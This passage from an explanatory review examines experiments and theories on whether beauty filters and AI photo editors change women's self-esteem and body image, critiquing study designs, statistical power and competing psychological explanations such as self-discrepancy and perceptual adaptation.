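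The experiment randomised the Instagram pictures and not the editing, so it doesn't show that editing causes dissatisfaction, although it is often taken to. No group took a selfie and left it unedited, so the drop could come from taking the selfie, as it apparently did in Toronto. The link with the extent of editing is only a correlation, since a woman who sees more to dislike in her photo will both edit more and end up less satisfied.

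The design does test the reverse explanation, that dissatisfaction leads to editing. Women who saw the thin pictures became more dissatisfied with their bodies and faces, but they did not edit for longer or more extensively than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that a brief drop in satisfaction leads people to edit their photos. It is weaker evidence about lasting unhappiness with one's looks, and it is also limited because everyone in the study had been told to edit.

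### A filter that raised appearance self-esteem

Niu's *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive* (2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether a beauty filter changes self-esteem. The participants were 205 female first-year students at a university in central China. Niu randomly assigned the first 150 to look at themselves on a tablet through either a beauty filter or the ordinary front camera, with 75 in each group. The other 55, who had signed up later, all got the filter, and Niu used them only to look for differences among filter users.

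Five students from the same university had picked the filter from six popular ones because it improved their appearance without seeming fake. It cleared and lightened the skin, slimmed the face, enlarged the eyes and added make-up. Participants looked at themselves twice. They thought they were checking the equipment the first time and judging the camera's resolution and colours the second time, which lasted 15 seconds. They took no pictures and posted nothing.

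The women who saw themselves through the filter then reported higher appearance self-esteem than those who used the ordinary camera (β = 0.169, p = 0.021). With two groups of equal size, this is a difference of about 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.6). Their positive mood was also higher (β = 0.208, or about 0.42 standard deviations). Niu also looked for differences within the filter group, leaving out eight women who saw no improvement in their looks. Among the rest, those who thought the filter had improved their looks more had higher appearance self-esteem, the opposite of what Niu had predicted.

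The result on mood is the less convincing of the two. The questionnaire asked how the women had felt while evaluating the app, so their answers may partly reflect the pleasure of trying a good app. Niu measured appearance self-esteem with four of the six standard items, dropping two about body size and shape because they fitted poorly with the rest. The shortened measure better suits a filter that changes the face.

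A larger worry is that, by chance, the women in the filter group had higher trait self-esteem before the experiment, by about half a standard deviation. A gap of that size arises about once in 500 randomisations. Niu adjusted for trait self-esteem and earlier satisfaction with appearance, which should remove most of the group's initial advantage. It won't remove quite all of it, because questionnaires measure both imperfectly and Niu did not measure momentary appearance self-esteem before the women saw themselves.

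Niu also measured implicit self-esteem, which is meant to capture how readily people associate themselves with good things without thinking about it. Participants sort words as fast as they can, and they score higher if they are quicker when words such as "me" share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words. After adjustment for the women's earlier scores, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (β = −0.077, p = 0.313).

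A second analysis of the same scores found that implicit self-esteem fell in both groups and fell further with the filter (p = 0.006). It would be easy to read this as hidden harm beneath a surface lift. But the filter group had also started about half a standard deviation higher on this test, and scores that are high partly by luck tend to come down when people repeat it. Earlier and later scores correlated at about 0.47, so with no effect at all the expected lead afterwards would be:

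0.47 × 0.51 ≈ 0.24 standard deviations

The filter group would then lose 0.27 standard deviations relative to the other group even if the filter did nothing. The adjusted analysis accounts for this, so it is the better guide. Niu mentions the same explanation, but also the possibility that the filter reminded the women of a standard they fell short of.

### Smaller and related experiments

*The effects of real-time Augmented Reality Filters on self-esteem* (Theuvenet, 2026), a Leiden University master's thesis, is unusual in measuring both trait and state self-esteem. Eleven women recorded a short personal video while watching themselves on screen, believing the next participant would see it. Six had a "touch-up" filter that smoothed the skin, narrowed the face and nose and enlarged the lips. The other five had a "touch-down" filter that widened the face and nose and added dark circles under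 the eyes.

On a scale from 1 to 4, appearance self-esteem fell by 0.11 with the flattering filter and did not change with the unflattering one (p = 0.453). Trait self-esteem, measured on Rosenberg's scale, fell by 0.10 with the flattering filter and 0.22 with the unflattering one (p = 0.268). The thesis studied so few women that it provides almost no evidence about which filter is worse. Overall state self-esteem dropped in both groups, and Theuvenet suggests that watching oneself on video for an audience may have hidden any effect of the filters. This is a guess, because the study had no group that saw no filter.

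Theuvenet also summarises an experiment by Dijkslag and colleagues (2024), in which body satisfaction fell after people saw themselves with beautifying AR filters but did not change significantly with distorting ones. This conflicts with Niu's result, although the two studies measured different outcomes. *Augmented self* (2021) reports three lab experiments with AR make-up mirrors in which the effect depended on participants' self-esteem, so differences in self-esteem might be one reason studies disagree.

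There is little evidence of this kind on TikTok's Bold Glamour, the filter that caused most alarm. It gives users a glossier, more sculpted face, so seamlessly that psychologists have worried about its effect on how people see themselves. PsyPost reports that Toms, Fritsch and colleagues compared one filtered and one unfiltered photograph of each of ten women, but they analysed the faces and left the psychological effects to future research. *Digital selfie editing shows sex specific associations*, from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, does cover how people felt. Participants edited a selfie, then rated how satisfied they were with their face in the original and edited versions. But everyone did the same tasks, so the study has no randomised comparison.

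Soman and colleagues also cite a newer experiment by Dietel and Vocks (2026), in which people saw beauty filters applied to their own and others' faces. Dietel and Vocks measured body appreciation, but not as an outcome of seeing the filters.

| Study | Who saw or made an altered picture | Comparison | Self-esteem as an outcome? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz | 63 adults with a slimming filter on their own face | 79 watched someone else use it; 45 had a blue tint | No | More comparison and a stronger preference for the filtered picture; other effects only through mediators |
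| Mills and colleagues | 37 women who could retouch a selfie before posting it | 37 posted it untouched; 36 read an article | No, only a single rating of confidence | Felt less attractive than the readers, but no less than women who posted untouched selfies |
| Tiggemann and colleagues | 130 women who edited a selfie | No group without editing | No | Worse mood and more facial dissatisfaction |
| Niu | 75 students with a beauty filter | 75 saw themselves through an ordinary camera | Yes, appearance and implicit | Appearance self-esteem higher; implicit not clearly different |
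| Theuvenet | 6 women with a flattering filter | 5 had an unflattering filter | Yes, trait and state, including appearance | No detectable difference |

### What the comparison group saw

Much of the apparent evidence of harm depends on a comparison with people who did not look at themselves. Several of the experiments suggest that looking at oneself does some harm even without a filter. Women in Toronto felt less attractive after posting an unedited selfie, and in China implicit self-esteem fell even among women who had only looked into an ordinary camera. The small Memoji study that Soman and colleagues reviewed also suggests this, although the benefit of hiding one's face behind a cartoon (d = 1.05) is implausibly large for a scale designed to measure lasting self-esteem.

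The right comparison depends on what people would do without a filter. If they would take the same selfie unfiltered, Niu's design fits. But some people may take selfies only because a filter makes the result bearable. Their alternative is no picture, so any harm from inspecting their own face should also count as harm from the filter. The article group in the Toronto study is closer to that situation, although those women also avoided the strain of posting.

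The choice of comparison does not explain the whole disagreement. The studies by Niu and by Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz both had control groups who saw their own faces, yet they reached different conclusions. They also differed in the participants' age and country and in the filter used. More importantly, they measured different things, so both results could be correct. A woman who has just seen herself with clear skin may feel prettier for the moment and also wish she looked like the picture.

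### Guessing the purpose

A few participants who guess a study's purpose and answer to please the researcher can create a false result. If one in five people in the filter group reports feeling one standard deviation worse for this reason, the group's average falls by 0.2 standard deviations. That is a small effect by Cohen's convention, and it might be mistaken for a real effect of the filter.

The risk looks greatest in the slimming-filter experiment. Participants knew which filter they had used, and soon after watching their faces get thinner, they answered questions about whether they wanted to lose weight. Someone who has read that filters harm women's body image could easily guess the hypothesis.

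Mills and colleagues advertised their study as one about personality and social media. The women marked their answers on lines without numbers, so that they could not easily repeat their earlier answers. At the end, the researchers asked the women what they thought the study's purpose was, and found no sign that guessing it had affected the results. However, the consent form had warned everyone that they might have to post a selfie, so anxiety may have fallen in the article group because those women were relieved that they didn't have to.

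Niu did the most to hide the experiment's purpose. The students believed they were taking part in two separate studies, and they had answered questions about their usual self-esteem a week earlier. Tape covered the parts of the screen that would have identified the app. When Niu later explained the experiment by email, nobody said they had suspected its purpose. Even so, when the survey asked whether the camera was in beauty mode, 93% of the women with the filter answered correctly, and they may have thought it was supposed to make them feel prettier.

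Hiding a study's purpose makes it harder to measure how each participant changes. Niu did not ask about appearance self-esteem before the women saw themselves, partly because answering the same questions twice can change the answers. Mills and colleagues did ask twice, so they could measure each woman's change, but a woman who rates her attractiveness before and after taking a selfie has a strong hint about what the researchers want to know.

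### One exposure, measured within minutes

All of these experiments measured people's feelings on the day, usually within minutes. None of those in the table followed up the next day, so their results don't show whether the effects lasted. The timing may also hide harm. Niu's participants answered the questionnaire straight after seeing the flattering image. If a filter hurts people when they next look in a mirror, a study that ends before then will record only the pleasant effect.

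Most participants had also seen many altered pictures of themselves before the experiment. Niu describes beauty filters as a daily experience for young Chinese women. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of one more look on people already used to filters, which may be very different from the effect of years of looking.

This makes it easier to reconcile Niu's result with the Chinese panel study, in which women who edited more than usual were less satisfied with their bodies six months later. Regular editing could lower satisfaction over months even though each picture raises it for an hour. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some regular users to give up filters for several weeks. Those who continued would use their own filters, which would avoid a limitation of the experiments in which the researchers chose the filter.

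### How many people an experiment needs

Small experiments often miss real effects. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result when an effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 reach the threshold and a further 0.84 ensure that four results in five exceed it. Solving for n gives:

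n = 2 × (2.8 / d)² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.5 therefore takes about 63 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 takes about 390. The slimming-filter experiment averaged 62 per group, about enough to detect a medium effect, but its key comparison was between groups of 63 and 45, for which the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 0.55. With 37 women in each selfie group, Mills and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 0.65 or more between retouched and untouched selfies. If the true difference were 0.2, they had only about a 13% chance of finding it. With eleven women, the Leiden study could reliably detect a difference between filters only if it were nearly two standard deviations or more, which is far larger than anyone expects of a filter.

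Low power also makes the significant results less trustworthy. In a comparison of 37 people with 37 others, a difference must reach about 0.46 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction will be more than double the true effect. Journals tend to prefer significant findings, so published studies of this size can look consistent and still greatly exaggerate the effect.

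Researchers need fewer people if they measure everyone beforehand, because this removes much of the variation unrelated to the filter. If earlier and later scores correlate at 0.7, the number needed per group falls by about half, from 390 to roughly 200. Among the experiments in the table that compared one kind of face picture with another, the largest randomised group had 79 people.

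## Why an improved picture of oneself might hurt or help

Premise 3, that the harm comes from seeing an improved version of oneself, is plausible but poorly tested. In a survey of filter users, lower self-acceptance was linked in particular to using filters to idealise one's appearance, which fits the premise. But in experiments with virtual make-up, some women felt further from their ideal after seeing their altered face, while others felt closer to it. Those who felt further away may not have seen the altered face as an improvement.

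Psychologists have several explanations of why an improved picture of oneself might hurt. The explanations lead to different predictions, and one applies even if the picture isn't an improvement.

### The gap between actual and ideal

According to self-discrepancy theory, which the psychologist Tory Higgins set out in 1987, people feel more dejected the wider the gap they see between their actual self (how they think they are) and their ideal self (how they would like to be). A flattering picture could widen the gap by turning a vague wish for a slimmer face into a precise one, or by making the real face seem worse. If a woman rates her looks at 4 out of 7 and would like to be a 5, a picture that raises her ideal to 5.5 widens the gap by half, even though she thinks no less of her real face.

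If this explanation is right, the picture should hurt only when it is closer to the person's ideal than their real face is. A woman who likes her nose should not feel worse after seeing herself with a smaller one.

The lab experiments with AR make-up mirrors in *Augmented self* directly measured the gap between how attractive women thought they were and how attractive they wanted to be. The women rated, from 1 to 7, the accuracy of the statement "I am extremely attractive" and of a statement that they would ideally like to be extremely attractive. The researchers subtracted the first rating from the second. Some days earlier, the women had also answered questions about their appearance self-esteem.

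In the first experiment, 111 women at a British university arrived without make-up and described their own faces in detail. One group did so while a tablet showed them wearing virtual foundation, mascara, eyeshadow and lipstick. Another group saw their plain faces on the same tablet, and a third had no mirror. In the second experiment, 76 women from a Norwegian business school simply looked at the tablet, with or without the make-up. The published coefficients show how the make-up changed the gap, compared with the plain mirror, at each level of appearance self-esteem (also from 1 to 7):

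British experiment: change in gap = −2.81 + 0.76 × appearance self-esteem

Norwegian experiment: change in gap = −4.88 + 0.86 × appearance self-esteem

The slopes are similar, so in both experiments the make-up had a worse effect on women who already liked their looks. But for a woman who scores 4.7, the make-up widens the gap by about 0.8 points in the British experiment and narrows it by about 0.8 points in the Norwegian one, and both results are statistically significant. So self-esteem can't be the only thing that determines whether the altered face helps or hurts.

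The researchers think the results differed because the women did different tasks. The British women had to study their faces, and those with high appearance self-esteem rated their actual attractiveness lower with the make-up. The Norwegian women only glanced at their faces, and those with low appearance self-esteem lowered their ideal. This is a reasonable guess, but no experiment compared the two tasks directly, and the samples also came from different countries.

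*How AR filters impact people's self-image* (Javornik, Marder and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, reports that the gap was 44% larger with AR for people with higher self-esteem and 16% smaller for people with lower self-esteem. In the original paper, neither of the first two experiments found both effects to be significant, although the summary reads as if they were a single finding.

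A third experiment, with 123 women, casts doubt on whether the make-up was an improvement. Among women with high appearance self-esteem, those who saw themselves with make-up said their face was further from how they would ideally like to look than those who saw their plain reflection did. This was true even when they had chosen the lipstick and eyeshadow themselves. The poorer the match with their ideal, the wider the gap tended to be. When the researchers had earlier tested the make-up on photographs of four women, outside raters found only one of them significantly more attractive with it. The gap may therefore have widened because confident women dislike seeing themselves in make-up that doesn't suit them, rather than because they compared badly with a better-looking version of themselves.

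The question about attractiveness was also ambiguous, because a woman who saw herself on the screen with make-up could have rated that image instead of her own face. In the British experiment, attractiveness ratings were 0.97 points higher for each extra point of appearance self-esteem in the plain mirror, but only 0.30 points higher with the make-up. This weaker link would be expected if some women were rating the image.

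In *Filtering the reality*, Kumar and Agarwal (2024) interviewed 18 users of AR filters and concluded that the filters widened the gap. According to Soman and colleagues, though, this happened through comparison with other people's filtered pictures, so the finding is only weak evidence that filtered pictures of oneself widen the gap.

### Comparing oneself with oneself

In 1954 Leon Festinger proposed social comparison theory, the idea that people judge themselves by comparison with others. In social self-comparison, people compare themselves with an altered picture of themselves instead. Dolan quotes one of the researchers behind the idea of social self-comparison, who had seen a TikTok video of a woman digitally slimming her body. The woman called the result her ideal body and said it motivated her to lose weight.

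A person can easily discount a comparison with a model, who has a different bone structure and a make-up artist. An altered picture of oneself is harder to discount because it starts from the person's own features, so the improvement may seem within reach. It also shows exactly which features fall short. The person takes the picture as a standard and judges their real face more harshly against it.

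Social self-comparison differs from self-discrepancy in when the harm should occur. Under self-discrepancy, once a picture has raised someone's ideal, they could feel dissatisfied without looking at anything. Social self-comparison requires a comparison, so the picture should hurt more if the person looks in a mirror straight afterwards than if they put the phone away. This theory also predicts that a filter hurts more on one's own face than on a stranger's, which the slimming-filter experiment only partly tested.

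### Watching oneself from outside

Objectification theory, which Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts published in 1997, describes how women learn to look at their own bodies as an observer would. A filter could encourage this by keeping a person's attention on how they look to others. They would then check their appearance more often, which would bring shame and anxiety.

Self-objectification doesn't require a flattering picture. If it is the whole explanation, a plain selfie should do as much harm as an improved one when the person studies both equally closely, and Premise 3 would be false. The Toronto experiment fits this explanation, because women felt less attractive after posting a selfie whether or not they could retouch it.

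The British mirror experiment suggests the opposite. Women who described their faces without a mirror rated their own attractiveness lowest, averaging 2.8 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for those who saw themselves in virtual make-up and 3.8 for those who saw their plain faces. Looking closely at themselves evidently did not make these women feel less attractive than thinking about their faces did. The three groups also reported similar self-awareness, but the questionnaire was a poor measure of self-objectification because it covered inner thoughts as well as looks.

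Better evidence that idealisation matters comes from a survey of 536 active AR filter users that Ana Javornik and other researchers published in 2022. It distinguished between using filters to present an ideal self, to present one's true self and to transform oneself into something different. Soman and colleagues report how strongly each motive predicted self-acceptance and positive mood:

| Motive for using filters | Self-acceptance | Positive mood |
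|---|---|---|
| To present an ideal self | −0.269 | Not given in the review |
| To present one's true self | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| To transform oneself | 0.148 | 0.160 |

Of the three motives, only the idealising one went with lower self-acceptance. If spending time on one's own image were enough to cause harm, we would expect all three to. The San Diego survey found a similar contrast between appearance-improving and "goofy" filters. Self-objectification could also explain the pattern if people study their faces more closely when they want to look ideal than when they want to look goofy.

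A more basic limitation of the survey is that everyone in it used filters, so it can't show that idealising use is worse than not using filters at all, as Soman and colleagues point out. The researchers also didn't assign people's motives, so low self-acceptance may have come before the motive to idealise. And the survey measured why people used filters, not what the filters did to their faces. Someone might use a skin-smoothing filter to hide a passing rash and regard the result as their true self.

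### When the altered face starts to look normal

Unlike the explanations so far, perceptual adaptation concerns how people see their faces rather than how they evaluate them. After people look at a distorted face for a while, an ordinary face looks distorted in the opposite direction. *Visual adaptation and face perception* describes experiments in which looking at a face squeezed from the sides made the original look stretched sideways. Similarly, according to *Body Image Distortion and Exposure to Extreme Body Types*, people who have been looking at bodies edited to be thinner see unaltered bodies as wider than they are.

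A common explanation is that people judge each face against a norm built up from the faces they have seen, and that every new face shifts the norm slightly. Someone who often sees their own face slimmed would come to see their real face as too wide. They could make this mistake without caring about their looks or comparing their real face with the slimmed one. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the person to adjust a picture of their face until it looks accurate. If their norm has shifted, they should make the face too narrow.

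*Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics* (Buerling, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adapt to filtered skin. In the first experiment, 48 people looked at photographs of celebrities for a few seconds at a time. One group saw faces with heavily blurred skin, another saw faces with heavily sharpened skin, and a third saw unaltered photographs. Shortly after each face, participants saw two versions of a photograph, one untouched and the other slightly blurred or sharpened, and had to pick the original.

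After seeing blurred faces, participants mistook the slightly blurred version for the original 17% of the time, compared with 4% after seeing sharpened faces. The blurred faces shifted their judgement, but they still usually recognised the original when the alternative was smoother. All the groups also tended to choose slightly sharpened faces over the originals, perhaps because visible pores make a photograph look more authentic.

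The shift also appeared with celebrities whom participants had not just seen in altered form. This suggests that other people's filtered pictures could affect how someone sees faces, perhaps including their own. A difference between the blurred and sharpened groups remained after five minutes, but an experiment with a three-second delay was inconclusive. Upside-down faces also produced the effect, so it may be a general response to blur rather than a change in how people remember faces. Buerling and colleagues found no substantial evidence that memory for faces robustly stores such filter effects.

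The experiments show adaptation, but they are far from showing that it harms self-esteem. Participants never saw their own faces altered, the filters didn't slim anything, and nobody measured how participants felt about themselves. People's perception of their own face might also be harder to shift than their perception of a celebrity's, because they see their real face every day.

Conwill, Anthony and Scheirer (2024), in *Has the Virtualization of the Face Changed Facial Perception?*, looked for signs that edited faces already seem normal. They showed Americans photographs of 485 unfamiliar people, some retouched and others with AR effects. Participants mostly judged retouched faces, including slimmed ones, as no stranger than unedited faces, but they found the AR faces strange. The researchers suggest that retouched faces have become a "new normal". A one-time survey can't show this, because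 mild retouching may never have looked strange. The researchers also deliberately chose AR effects that differ from retouching, mostly things like masks and virtual objects, so the results are weak evidence about AR beauty filters.

### Taking the better picture for oneself

A flattering picture could also make people feel more attractive and put them in a better mood, if they recognise the face as their own and take the improvement as a fact about themselves. *Filters and audiences* cites research in which appearance-enhancing filters raised users' mood and self-confidence. Niu found a rise in appearance self-esteem, which fits this explanation well.

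An improved picture can make people feel better about their looks only if they accept the altered face as their own. Conwill and colleagues describe a study in which participants had trouble telling an unaltered photograph of themselves from one with smaller features, and about half preferred themselves with a smaller nose. But Buerling and colleagues describe an experiment by Fribourg and others in which people often found filtered versions of their own faces less familiar and less attractive, and identified with them less as the distortion grew. The benefit should therefore be greatest for people who think the picture looks like them. If people who regard it as obviously fake feel just as good, some other explanation, such as the fun of using a filter, is more likely.

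The Norwegian mirror experiment is weaker support than it may appear. After seeing themselves in virtual make-up, women with low appearance self-esteem felt closer to their ideal because they lowered that ideal. If they had accepted the made-up face as their own, they should have rated their actual attractiveness higher instead. Javornik and colleagues suggest that these women realized a change they had thought impossible was within reach. That could be comforting, but it might also encourage them to spend more time and money on changing their looks.

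Getting closer to the ideal doesn't clearly make people kinder to themselves either. In a survey that accompanied the mirror experiments, 184 British women tried on virtual make-up at home. Those whose chosen look better matched their ideal had a smaller gap, and a smaller gap went with more self-compassion (an indirect association of 0.12). But among women with the same gap, a better match went with less self-compassion (−0.17). The two associations nearly cancel out, adding up to −0.05.

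Accepting the picture may also hurt later, when the person sees themselves without it. For *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?*, Zhang, Hao and Li (2026) interviewed 45 Chinese filter users aged 18 to 44. Some had settled into moderate, natural-looking retouching, while others depended heavily on filters and avoided unedited pictures of themselves. Avoiding such pictures might preserve the good feeling by preventing a comparison. It might equally mean that the person already finds their real face hard to look at, and interviews can't show whether the avoidance or the discomfort came first.

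### The same face, once and every day for a month

The explanations are easiest to tell apart over time. Suppose a woman sees a version of her face that is 5% narrower, and likes it. She sees it every day for a month, then stops.

| Explanation | After one look | After a month of daily looks | After she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-discrepancy | She feels worse once the picture raises her ideal | The gap stays wide, but stops growing once the picture has become her ideal | She stays dissatisfied until her ideal changes |
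| Social self-comparison | She feels worse when she next sees her real face | Each new comparison hurts again | The harm soon fades |
| Self-objectification | She feels about as bad as after studying a plain selfie | Checking her face becomes a habit, even away from the phone | The habit may continue |
| Perceptual adaptation | No noticeable change | Her real face looks too wide | Her real face gradually looks normal again as she sees it in mirrors |
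| Accepting the picture as herself | She feels more attractive | The lift lasts as long as she believes the picture | She may feel let down by her reflection |

How far adaptation would go depends on how often she also sees her real face. Suppose each look moves her sense of a normal width 2% of the way towards the face in front of her. (The rate is made up, but the principle holds for other rates.) If her real face has a width of 100 and the slimmed one 95, one look at the slimmed picture moves the norm from 100 to 99.9, which is too little to notice. If she looks once a day at the picture and then once in a mirror, the norm falls to about 98.3 after thirty days, and her real face looks almost 2% too wide. If she still looks at the picture once a day but in the mirror three times, the norm falls only to about 98.9. Avoiding mirrors and unedited pictures would therefore make adaptation worse.

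Several of these processes could happen in the same person. She might feel prettier each time she sees the picture while her real face slowly begins to look wrong to her.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign people to see either a slimmed or an accurate picture of themselves every day for a month. They would ask participants how they felt right after seeing the picture and again after looking in a mirror, and have them adjust a photograph until it looked accurate. Equal harm in both groups would suggest self-objectification and count against premise 3. If people in the slimmed group felt worse only after the mirror and still judged the width of their faces correctly, social self-comparison would be the better explanation. None of the studies described here followed people for a month in this way, so the evidence for premise 3 is still mainly one survey of motives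 and experiments that lasted a few minutes.

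## Whether greater realism makes the effect stronger

Generative editors can make more polished pictures than beauty filters, but a polished picture may look less like the user, and premise 4 requires a convincing version of them. It is also unclear whether a more convincing picture does more harm. People might find it harder to dismiss, or they might feel better because they believe they look like that. No published experiment appears to have measured self-esteem or body image after people saw a generative edit of their own photo, so the evidence on both points is indirect.

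### Four kinds of realism

An edited picture of the user can be realistic in four ways: how much it looks like a good photograph (photographic quality), how much it looks like the user (likeness), how possible the user believes it is for them to look that way (attainability), and how hard the alteration is to notice. A picture can have photographic quality without likeness, as when a studio-quality portrait gives the user someone else's nose, or likeness without photographic quality.

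Generative tools do best on photographic quality. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults rated headshots that they believed came from social media profiles. They rated AI-generated headshots higher for quality than professional photographs of the same people, but rated pictures lower when told that AI had made them. By contrast, a beauty filter starts from what the phone's camera captures, so harsh light or an unflattering angle usually remains.

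Filters preserve likeness better than generative editors because they adjust the user's real image, while a generative editor redraws it and may change features the user never mentioned. It also matters who judges the likeness. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) includes a questionnaire in which people rate, from 1 to 3, how similar a generated portrait is to an everyday photo. Other people can judge whether two pictures show the same person, but they may miss a change to the nose that the person pictured would notice at once.

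How attainable an edited look is depends more on the edit than on the tool. Someone who asks an AI editor for a shorter haircut can soon get one in real life, but a smaller nose takes surgery. Beauty filters mostly add make-up and make changes like the smaller nose. An AI editor can make either kind of change, so its pictures could be more or less attainable than a filter's.

Whether people notice an alteration depends largely on its size. Flores Bravo and Ramenzoni (2025), in *Perceptions of A.I.-Enhanced Bodies*, showed 24 young adults pictures of strangers' bodies and asked whether AI had enhanced them. Women recognised 91% of the AI-enhanced pictures of women, and men recognised 83%. But women also thought half of the unaltered pictures of women were enhanced, so their high score partly reflects a readiness to suspect AI. The researchers had also told the AI to make conspicuous changes,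 such as enlarging the breasts or flattening the stomach. Participants found it harder to identify subtler edits the researchers had made with an ordinary app.

People may be quicker to notice changes to their own faces than to strangers' faces. Conwill and colleagues found that Americans mostly judged retouched photographs of strangers to be unaltered. They also describe an earlier AR study in which participants thought a filter made them look significantly different even when it had changed little. People who use a filter or an editor normally know they have altered the picture, and they can check by switching the filter off or opening the original photo. They are more likely to miss an editor's change if it is small and they didn't request it.

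Premise 4 therefore holds for photographic quality but not reliably for likeness. It is most plausible for a modest edit that leaves the rest of the face unchanged.

### Why a more convincing picture could hurt more or less

The argument that realism makes the effect stronger builds on social self-comparison, in which people measure themselves against the altered picture. The comparison hurts only if they take the picture seriously. People have little reason to discount a photograph of themselves with slightly clearer skin and a slightly narrower jaw, whereas few would feel inadequate beside a cartoon princess with their eyes. Marie Claire's first-person account, *AI Edited My Face Without Asking. At First I Laughed It Off*, quotes the view that subtle, automatic AI changes "may be more powerful than traditional filters" in shaping how people see themselves. This is a prediction, and it could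 be wrong even if users take the picture seriously.

The opposing argument is that users see a close enough likeness as their own face and are pleased with it, so they don't measure themselves against it. An obvious fantasy would also do little harm, because they would dismiss it. The most harmful picture would be believable enough for users to compare themselves with it, but too different for them to accept as their own face.

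A simple model shows what this would mean. Let L be the likeness of the picture, from 0 to 1. Suppose that the chance of a user taking the picture seriously is L, and that the chance of such a user accepting it as their own face is also L. If only users who take it seriously without accepting it feel worse, then:

chance of feeling worse = L × (1 − L)

The result is 16% at a likeness of 0.2, 25% at 0.5 and 9% at 0.9. Harm increases as likeness rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but by 0.9 it has fallen below its level at 0.2. The figures are invented, and the model ignores that users who accept the picture may be disappointed when they next look in a mirror. But if harm does rise and then fall as likeness increases, we can't tell from a study showing that filters hurt people whether a more lifelike editor would hurt them more or less, because that depends on where filters already are on the curve.

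The other kinds of realism could also work in both directions:

| Property of the picture | Why it might hurt | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| High photographic quality | It looks like proof of how good the user could look | Better lighting can please the user without changing their face |
| An attainable look | The user may blame themselves for not having it | The user can go and get the haircut |
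| An alteration that is hard to notice | The user can't allow for a change they can't see | The user sees no gap between the picture and their face |

### Taking a better-looking face for one's own

In 2008 the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch tested whether people mistake a more attractive version of their face for the real one. According to Scientific American's *Think You're Good-Looking?*, they photographed students with neutral expressions and, two to four weeks later, asked them to pick out their actual face from eleven images. The other images blended the student's face, to varying degrees, with either a very attractive composite face or the faces of people with a craniofacial syndrome. Students tended to pick a more attractive version.

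This does not seem to be a general preference for attractive faces. Epley said in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Face-off* that participants did not remember a research assistant's face as better-looking than it was.

If people think they look better than they do, a mild edit may only make the photo match what they already believe. Suppose a woman's face would score 50 out of 100 for attractiveness, but she thinks of it as a 54. An edited photo that scores 56 is only 2 points above what she believes she looks like, while the untouched photo is 4 points below it. The untouched photo could then disappoint her more than the edited one. This might be one reason women in the Toronto experiment felt less attractive after posting an unretouched selfie.

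The finding therefore supports the argument that a close likeness pleases, but only for small improvements. Epley and Whitchurch tested recognition and did not measure whether seeing the better version changed how the students felt. The students also didn't know which image was real, whereas someone who has just typed "make my nose smaller" does, so the result applies better to changes that users don't notice. The bias was stronger in people who scored higher on implicit measures of self-worth, though it was unrelated to their scores on self-worth questionnaires. If people with a poor opinion of themselves are less inclined to accept a flattering face as their own, they may also get less pleasure from it.

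The bias may also weaken when people look for longer. In *‘Magic cosmetic fillers’*, Cazzato, Ellis and Makris (2024) blended the faces of 30 young women with those of strangers who had had lip or cheek fillers. Each blend appeared for half a second or two seconds, and the participant judged whether it showed her or the other woman. At half a second, participants leaned towards seeing themselves. At two seconds, their judgements shifted towards the other woman, and this shift was associated with greater acceptance of cosmetic surgery and more worry about supposed defects in their looks.

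People usually study an edited portrait for longer than two seconds, so they may find it less convincing than quick recognition tests suggest. But the experiment is an imperfect test of flattering edits. A separate group of women rated the strangers' faces only 61 out of 100 for attractiveness on average, so blending in more of a stranger did not necessarily make a participant's face more attractive. The researchers also removed blemishes from the participants' own photographs, so even the image that counted as entirely "self" was retouched.

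### Lifelike doubles and subtle edits

Soman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Fiedler and others (2025) that varied how closely virtual humans resembled the participant. Sixty people used AR to look at photorealistic figures, some built from a scan of the participant's own body and others generic. The researchers could make each figure up to 35% lighter or heavier than the participant, and they varied whether it copied the participant's movements or moved independently.

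Participants identified more with the figures that looked like them, and felt more as though those bodies were their own. They also estimated the weight of these figures more accurately. Whether the figures copied the participants' movements mattered less, which suggests that following the user's face may not give an AR filter much advantage over a still portrait that is a good likeness. However, going from whole bodies to faces is a large extrapolation.

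Soman and colleagues suggest that a close likeness may protect people, because the lifelike figures did not make participants see their looks more negatively, whereas studies of idealising filters report that effect. But their own summary of the experiment mentions self-esteem and concern about body shape only as traits that influenced the weight estimates, so the experiment can't show that participants' feelings about themselves stayed the same. It does show that likeness makes people identify with a figure, which both sides of the argument already assume. Someone who identifies with a slimmer double might enjoy it or feel bad about not matching it.

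Interviews with people who edit their own selfies suggest that both can happen. *Cinch, filter, erase* (Coffey, Dobson and colleagues, 2025) draws on research with nearly 80 people aged 18 to 24 in Melbourne and Newcastle, Australia. According to the University of Newcastle, the researchers interviewed 33 people and ran group workshops with 56 who took selfies and used editing apps, most often Facetune. About a third of participants described making dramatic changes, now or in the past, such as reshaping the nose or narrowing the waist.

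One participant, Abigail, said that the subtler the editing, "the easier it is to actually see yourself as that version". This supports the idea that people more readily accept an edited image that closely resembles them. But in the same answer she said of the idealised version that "you just want it to be real", so she had not simply mistaken it for her own face. She could imagine herself as the person in the picture and still feel the difference, which the simple model above does not account for.

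Abigail also said that people's edits get subtler with practice. If her experience is typical, the people who make the most convincing edits by hand have also spent the most time examining their faces for things to fix. Beginners using a generative editor would avoid that scrutiny, but many more people would also end up with a convincing picture.

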